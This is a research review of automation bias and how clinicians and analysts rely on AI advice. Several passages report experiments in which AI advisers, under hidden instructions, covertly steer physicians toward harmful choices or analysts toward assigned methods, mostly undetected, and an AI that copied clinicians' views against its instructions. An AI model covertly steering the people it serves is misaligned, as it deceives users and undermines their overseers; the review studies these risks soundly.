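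The fall from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists is the difference between good and bad advice. It overstates the harm of bad advice compared with no advice, because the radiologists would have misread some of those mammograms anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares bad advice with no advice. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly marked a suspected aneurysm, the inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 without AI to 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers more in this study than in the mammography experiment, though 30 ratings per group is little evidence that anyone is immune.

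In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from ordinary models and from models with a systematic bias. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and a visual explanation of each prediction, but fell by 11.3 points with a biased model. The explanations for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have warned the clinicians. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

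Those trials used image-reading systems or imitations of them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues from 2025, used advice from a language model, GPT-4o. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the advice or ignore it. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

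The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect them from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm.

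### Why the rates differ so much

Rosbach and colleagues report automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, a participant who had been correct without the AI switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell.

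The denominator of 560 includes every case in which the AI was right or the specialist was initially wrong, and automation bias, on this definition, could not have occurred in any of them. The dermatology study shows how much the rate depends on the denominator. In 17 cases, a physician who was initially right ended up wrong after seeing a wrong answer from CORA. That is 2.3% of all decisions, 18% of CORA's errors, or 35% of the cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study from October 2026, counts automation bias only in trials with wrong advice, which will produce a higher rate than the method used for the pathologists.

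An average can dilute the effect in the same way. The 14-point loss in the trial by Qazi and colleagues is averaged over six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points on them. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who did might have been around 40 points. These figures are rough, but 40 points is much closer than 14 to the mammography results.

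The source of the errors also matters. Rosbach and colleagues used a working model that made its own mistakes on images from unfamiliar datasets. Dratsch and colleagues chose the wrong suggestions themselves and showed them after ten correct ones, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. A radiologist who worked for months with a system that was wrong 30% of the time would probably stop trusting it. Real errors might be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

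Pathologists showed automation bias equally often with and without time pressure, but their mistakes were larger under pressure. Rosbach and colleagues set a ten-second countdown for half of the images and found 19 cases of automation bias with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in frequency. In these cases, the pathologists' estimates differed from the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The pathologists also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had to hurry.

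Some of the pathologists' reversals may have been ordinary variation rather than automation bias, since people often give different estimates when they look at the same image twice. No group repeated the task without AI, so it is hard to say how many of the 38 would have changed anyway. The same applies to the 29 cases in which a pathologist moved with the AI from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one. The AI brought the pathologists' estimates closer to the truth overall, but when they followed it across the threshold, which determines whether the sample is fit for testing, they were wrong more often than right.

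Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that an older review found across several medical specialties. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong automated advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. Those figures come from studies of earlier decision aids, with different tasks and definitions, so they are a poor guide to how often a specialist would follow a current language model's error.

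### Correct advice that goes unused

A person can follow too much bad advice and too little good advice at the same time. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians failed to switch to a correct answer from CORA 61 times and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one from CORA only 17 times, mainly because CORA was usually right. As AI systems improve, failing to use good advice may therefore reduce accuracy more than automation bias does.

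*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They read chest X-rays from past patients, sometimes with an AI system's predictions and sometimes without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan. They scored each reading against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

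The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the patient's clinical history did. This is one of the few findings here that bear on the third link, because part of that history comes from the treating doctor, who will act on the report. An official who explains why they are asking may help an intermediary more than a better AI system would.

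The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how they did so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came partly from the same X-rays.

Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a patient is as likely to have pneumonia as not, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 4 to 1. The AI also gives odds of 4 to 1. If the two estimates were based on independent evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But if the AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the probability should stay at 80%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be too confident.

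Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that double counting can make AI assistance harmful but automation neglect alone cannot, because a person who underweights the advice still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. In the experiment, assistance improved readings when the AI was highly confident or the radiologist was unsure, and worsened them when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident.

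Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. An official would then receive some reports that no human had checked and others produced without the AI. The researchers used an image-reading algorithm published in 2019, so the right division of cases would be different today. Combining two opinions drawn from the same evidence may remain difficult even with better systems.

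Early trials of language models found a similar gap between aided physicians and the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

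The physicians in the GPT-4 group may never have seen many of the answers that earned GPT-4 its score, so the gap between 76% and 92% does not show how much good advice they rejected. The researchers ran GPT-4 with a prompt they had refined beforehand, while the physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask. Of the 25 physicians in the group, 16 used language models less than once a month or had never used one more than once.

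A second trial by Goh's group, published in 2025, tested decisions about managing patients instead of diagnosis. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, physicians scored higher with GPT-4 this time, but they took longer and did not outperform the model alone.

Newer trials have found larger gains, but the AI alone still tends to do at least as well. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that ended in May 2025. Physicians who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who could not, and the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Both groups had received training in AI, so the difference between them reflects access to the model rather than the training. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bokov and colleagues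 also summarise, physicians did better with AI as either a first or a second opinion than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Radiologists after several years with AI

An hour-long experiment cannot show how clinicians' reliance on an AI system changes as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, between 2019 and 2022. Their data covered 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists. The radiologists acted as intermediaries, writing reports on real patients for the treating doctors.

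The radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's all-clears and 84% of its alarms. They rejected 30% of its alarms in the first year but only 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say this could mean that the radiologists learned when the tool was right or that they gradually came to defer to it, but their data do not distinguish the two explanations.

When most patients are healthy, it makes sense for radiologists to treat alarms and all-clears somewhat differently. Earlier studies cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that similar tools flagged 88% of scans with a clot and cleared 86% of scans without one. If 150 out of 1,000 patients had a clot, such a tool would raise 132 correct alarms and 119 false ones, but only 18 of its 749 all-clears would be wrong. Radiologists who accepted 88% of the alarms would accept at least 88 false ones. Accepting that share would show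 excellent judgement if the tool seldom raised a false alarm.

Individual radiologists also differed greatly, even after five years with the tool. Some rejected half of its alarms, while others accepted almost all of them, so a treating doctor might get a very different check depending on who was on duty. Radiologists who hovered their cursor over about a quarter of the alarms agreed with the tool most often, at 91%. Agreement was 81% among both those who rarely hovered and those who often did. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely hovered bypassed the tool, while those who often hovered examined its alarms closely. If so, two radiologists who disagree with the tool equally often may be doing very different amounts of checking.

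Follow-up scans provide only weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the tool was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool did not flag, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the tool agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been mistaken, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients returned for a scan in that time, and they were probably not typical. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the tool was introduced, while the average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. The tool does not seem to have caused a large increase in fatal mistakes, but death rates are too crude a measure to detect a modest change in the quality of reports.

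A trial of a different system found no sign that physicians copied its output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not, and a statistical classifier could barely tell them apart. This is some evidence against automation bias, although the notes would also look alike if the physicians had hardly used the chatbot.

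### Pooled results

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that when the AI is more accurate than the person, its advice usually improves the person's performance, but the combination often still falls short of the AI alone.

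In-Mind's article suggests that people underestimate reliable systems, trust human judgement more than a machine's, and want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for. The wish to contribute may be especially strong in intermediaries, who are employed because somebody expects a human to add something. An analyst who reports that the system was right every day for a month may begin to look unnecessary.

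Whichever of the person or the AI performs better alone is a demanding standard for comparison, since an organisation has to test both to find out which is better. The pooled result also cannot show whether people catch the few AI errors that would do the most harm.

Bokov and colleagues describe two later meta-analyses from 2026 that focus on clinicians and language models. On several measures of diagnosis, clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one. The benefit varied with the model, type of case and study design, and the risk of bias was substantial, partly because journals tend to publish positive results. These averages compare aided clinicians with unaided ones, an easier test than the comparison with AI alone that Vaccaro and colleagues included.

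## Experiments with analysts who turn AI work into recommendations

Clinical trials usually score people against a known diagnosis, but much of an analyst's work has no right answer to score against. Someone who evaluates a government programme has to decide what to measure, whom to compare and how much weight to give each case, and competent people disagree about such choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code by itself. The agent does the calculations, and the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In October 2026 the company published a randomised trial of that assumption by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

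The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for its members. The cooperative's board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

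Farms had joined the service voluntarily, so those that joined may already have been better run than the others, and a simple comparison could mislead. The analysts had to make four choices about method before they reached the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
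| Method of comparison | Compare levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms the estimate covers | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

Two analysts can make different, defensible choices and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the advice raises productivity by 5% on 80 small farms and by 1% on 20 large ones, and the large farms grow 80% of the crop. An analyst who weights every farm equally finds an average gain of 4.2%, which is enough for the board. An analyst who weights farms by production finds a gain of 1.8%, and the service fails the test.

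For each participant and each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

### How much the coin flips decided

On the four choices of method, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so they would have matched it about 50% of the time if the agent had no influence. On average, they chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a 72-point effect, as Herdagdelen and colleagues report. Unless some analysts chose an option just to oppose the agent, about 72% of the choices would have gone the other way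 if the coin had landed differently.

Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the full paper, reports that the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal offered, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974.

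But analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed. The agent usually spoke first, so the 60% probably comes from a few dozen cases at most. IT之家 adds that none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did. These analysts had no errors to find in the agent's advice, whereas a radiologist can sometimes see that a suggestion is wrong.

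### From the choices to the recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation itself. Its lean towards extending or ending the service moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only one recommendation from each of 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. That effect was 23 points and was also not significant (p = 0.110).

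However, the agent's leans on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the final question, the analyst's choices of method had already produced an estimate, and the board's threshold largely determined what that estimate implied. In the example above, an agent that argued only for counting every farm equally would have led the analyst to estimate a gain of 4.2%, and would not have needed to argue for extending the service.

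The 82% figure comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not committed to in advance. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, so there were only about three analysts for each, and the prediction might be less accurate in a new group. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters for the design of reviews. If an official asked a second expert to check only whether the recommendation follows from the estimate, the expert would be checking the step where the agent had the least influence.

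### What the official would not hear

No real board read the reports, so the trial covers only the AI and the analyst. The researchers did ask the analysts to justify their choices, much as an official might. In response, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

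A board member who asked why the analyst had measured yield per hectare would therefore probably hear a good, confident argument and have no reason to suspect that the choice came from the software. Asking a second analyst might not help if that analyst had used the same agent and learned the same argument.

The analysts were not necessarily hiding anything. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people seldom name the colleague who gave them an argument they repeat. The analysts may also have been unaware of the influence. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price affected the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as strongly as it affected the students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the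 estate agents mostly said that they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

Asking analysts how much they relied on AI is a poor way to find out. An official would learn more from a log of the session, which would record whether the analyst or the AI proposed each choice first.

### Whether following the agent was a mistake

Both options were defensible at every step, so an analyst who followed the agent made no error in the usual sense. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance cannot measure this behaviour because they require a right answer. It is also reasonable for someone with no strong view to be persuaded by a good argument. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. They compared the same agent with two different leans and did not test a human adviser, so a confident senior colleague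 might have had just as much influence.

The agent also improved the work in other ways. According to IT之家, serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses by a small group that worked without AI, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The agent cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. A board that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably not have gained control, because it would have waited longer for reports and more than half of them would have been seriously flawed.

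The board loses its say in choices that are partly political. Weighting by production gives most influence to the large farms that grow most of the crop, while counting every farm equally gives more influence to the many small ones. A cooperative's members might feel strongly about which is fairer, and the board exists to settle such questions. If the agent makes the choice and the analyst presents it as a technical detail, the board never learns that it had a choice. The agent then holds the real authority over that question, even if every number in the report is correct.

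Some features of the trial probably gave the agent more influence than it would have at work. The researchers instructed it to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. An intelligence analyst who has covered one country for a decade may be harder to persuade. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data.

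The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the analysis that looks best once they have seen the data, so registering late offers less protection. This matters little for the 72-point effect, but somewhat more for the recommendation result, which was near the usual 5% threshold.

### Capture by the system

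This is the clearest experimental evidence so far that an AI system can capture an intermediary without a bribe, a threat or a lie. The lean was random, so the analysts' good judgement cannot explain why they kept agreeing with it. The capture was mild, since the analysts reported their estimates honestly and served the agent's preferences only in choosing how to make those estimates.

Agents have leans even when nobody assigns them at random. KIberblick reports that an agent given no instruction to favour anything made the same five choices in 91% of runs. Random leans would differ between analysts, so a board that commissioned several reports would see the disagreement. With the default agent, most analysts would hear the same arguments for the same options, and the board would receive several matching reports. Their agreement would add very little evidence, as it does when reviewers all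 follow one tool.

A supplier could also deliberately bias analysts' recommendations by influencing how the analysts measured success. The system would not have to lie or even mention the policy the supplier wanted, so an investigator who looked only for false statements would find nothing wrong.

### Advisers with hidden aims

The agent in Anthropic's trial argued honestly and changed sides when the data required it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *PNAS*, September 2026) tested AI advisers that worked against the person they advised. Each of the 233 participants considered three everyday problems, either about money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotions, such as a fight with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options, talked to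 an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The experiment compared three AI advisers. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden aim, set by instructions that awarded it 100 points if the person preferred a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. According to the published results given in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight, a shift of up to 38 percentage points for the financial problems and 20 for the emotional ones.

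The manipulation tactics did not reliably add to the effect, but they may have made the adviser's hidden aim easier to detect. In the financial problems, 13.2% of participants said, without being asked, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive when it had only a hidden aim, compared with 28.9% when it also had the tactics. Most participants still called both advisers helpful (86.8% and 78.9%), compared with 97.5% for the honest adviser. An organisation that judges an AI system by its analysts' satisfaction would probably not notice a hidden aim.

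Sabour and colleagues tested people who were making hypothetical choices for themselves and had no professional knowledge to draw on. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 225 physicians from 42 countries, using anonymised cases from neurocritical care, a field they all knew. Each physician worked with the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. One set told the model to steer the physician towards the correct options, and the other towards options a panel of experts had judged harmful.

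When the AI had adversarial instructions, physicians made the harmful choice at 49% of the decision points the researchers targeted, compared with 2% when it had helpful instructions. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians did not clearly do better. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians overall suspected that it was systematically steering them.

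These rates are far worse than in most of the trials with planted errors. A planted error usually appears once, whereas a conversational adviser can answer objections, raise new considerations and try again. In cheap-talk models, people discount a biased sender's advice only if they know about the bias, and almost none of these physicians did.

Both experiments measure what an AI system can do when someone instructs it to mislead, not how often real systems have hidden aims. They also cover only the AI and the person it advises. If a physician had been advising a hospital director instead of deciding alone, the director might have caught some of the harmful choices by asking a colleague. But those choices might also have been more convincing coming from a trusted physician who believed in them.

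### When the work looks finished

An analyst can also accidentally mislead an official by passing on work that looks complete but that nobody understands. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud as they worked with an AI agent. The group included data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The company had previously given this task to job applicants, who had several days and no AI.

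Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to invent a stand-in, such as counting employees as likely leavers if they worked very long hours. The mistake is to let the model use the same information to make its predictions. A model given employees' working hours will identify those with long hours almost perfectly, but that accuracy does not measure how well it predicts who will resign. Ma and colleagues had confirmed beforehand that the agent made this mistake when they gave it the whole task at once, and that it then reported an accuracy of around 90% or more.

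Fifteen participants built a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four were experts by the study's measure. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. Two others asked AI agents to criticise their own or each other's work, but neither check found the flaw.

Participants who kept more of the decisions for themselves tended to understand their work better but finish less of it. The seven with higher understanding scores completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whom the researchers could score. Two designers completed everything but could not explain how their models worked. Experts averaged 51% for understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to several agents and run out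 of time to review it.

An official with a deadline would probably prefer the finished analyses but would have trouble telling which ones to trust. The analyst's confidence would not be a reliable guide, because participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with this kind of work were more confident in what they produced, but their work was no better. Ministers who take an analyst's confidence rating at face value may learn more about the analyst's attitude to AI than about the quality of the analysis.

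Ma and colleagues also asked participants to find mistakes in a prepared analysis without any help from AI. Most participants caught most of the mistakes visible in the text, and 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who did not use a certain tool. None noticed that the text described a negative correlation when the figures showed correlations of about zero. A reader has to compare the claim with the evidence to find that mistake, and an official who receives only a written brief cannot do so.

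Serious flaws were more common in Ma and colleagues' study than in Anthropic's trial, where only 6% of the aided analyses had them, but the two tasks were very different. Ma and colleagues chose a task that the agent was known to get wrong, gave participants half as much time, and included many people with little training in statistics. Their agent also ran on an older model. The contrast suggests that an analyst's record with an agent on familiar work is a poor predictor of how well the pair will do on a task with an unfamiliar trap.

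The study had 20 participants, all from one company, so it is better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often they do. The participants also did not have to present their results to the company's leaders and answer for them. One designer said that they would not hand the whole job to an AI if they had that responsibility. The participants may therefore have checked less than they would before briefing an official.

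### Knowing that the advice came from an AI

How much an official knows about AI may affect how they treat an analyst's brief. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national-security scenario, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make an official more trusting without making them better at judging when to trust. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and they received the AI's advice directly rather than through an analyst.

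Experts may correct an AI more readily than they would a colleague. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts reviewed identical recommended grades for the same student work, but some believed the recommendations came from an AI and others believed they came from a human. When a recommendation was harsher than the expert would have been, experts raised the grade by more if they thought an AI had produced it. Parker reports that an "equity gap" in the grading was 22% larger when experts thought the recommendations came from an AI, but does not give the gap's size in either group or explain clearly how the researchers measured it.

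This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that people defer to AI. A grader who sees a recommended mark can compare it with their own view of the essay, while many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial had formed no view before the agent responded. A larger correction is also not necessarily a better one, since experts who overrule an AI more readily will probably also make wrong changes to more of its correct answers.

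A minister might question a recommendation from an AI more closely than one from a trusted analyst. If so, putting the analyst's name on an AI's recommendation without disclosing its source removes a reason to check it. In Anthropic's trial, 85% of the analysts explained their choices without mentioning the AI agent.

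## Experiments on making AI advice easier to check

In Anthropic's trial, the agent usually stated its view before the analyst had formed one, so an obvious remedy is to have the analyst answer first. Experts who have already written down an answer can compare it with the AI's and look again if the two differ. In the dermatology experiment, physicians corrected CORA's errors only when their own first answers had been right. The written answer also records what the expert thought before the AI had any influence.

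### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. The AI could also set the physician's opinion beside its own, mark where they differed and criticise each diagnosis.

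| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references only | 75% |
| The same physicians after the AI's second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. They were also about a minute faster per case, although that difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed instructions.

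This result is limited evidence against going first, because the trial did not test the situation where going first should help most. The AI scored 12 points higher than the unaided physicians, and its advice contained no planted errors. Anything that drew the physicians closer to the AI, including automation bias, would therefore have tended to raise their scores. A fair test of going first would need cases in which the AI is wrong and the physician could have known it.

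Having the physician go first also caused a problem that the researchers had not planned to study. They had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

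*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 published cases and simulated clinicians. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it themselves. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and 10.4 points for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, but less than five points for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning settings, so the effect may be smaller still in current models. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%.

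An official may be misled by agreement between an analyst and an AI if the AI sometimes copies the analyst's view. Suppose the analyst is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 87%, and their errors are independent. When the two agree, they are right 95% of the time. If the AI instead copies the analyst's view in half of the cases, they are right only 83% of the time when they agree, but a brief saying that they reached the same conclusion sounds just as reassuring.

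The analyst can avoid this by writing down a view but giving the AI only the case. Lopez and colleagues found two methods that help when the AI has to see the view. Telling it that the clinician was uncertain recovered the lost accuracy in the three models they tried. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32% to 5%.

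### Forcing people to think

Deciding first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance at the moment of decision. Doctors and pilots have long used others, such as checklists and a pause to rule out an alternative diagnosis. The idea rests on the theory that people mostly rely on fast, habitual judgement and think analytically only when something makes them. On this view, people form a general impression of whether the AI is any good and follow that instead of weighing each piece of advice.

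Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after clicking for it, answering alone, or waiting 30 seconds. The figures below are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

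| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing recovered almost half of the lost accuracy, but participants still did much better with no AI. The effects of the three obstacles did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to think that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

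Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy, because people also used good advice less. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, it raises average accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. Rounding could move that threshold by several points, but forcing, like adding a reviewer, is harder to justify when the AI is very accurate.

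Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If an organisation let its analysts choose their own software, they might therefore choose the version that protects them least. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among people who enjoy it less, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

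Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts, some containing planted errors, for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most. People who answered it did accept significantly fewer flawed drafts than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than those who answered neither. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question.

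*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a clearer failure, an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Another review, *Who Does What?*, cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse, and mentions that physicians become fatigued when software interrupts them too often. People who stop to think at an obstacle on the first day may click through it by the hundredth, and most of these experiments would miss that change because they last less than an hour.

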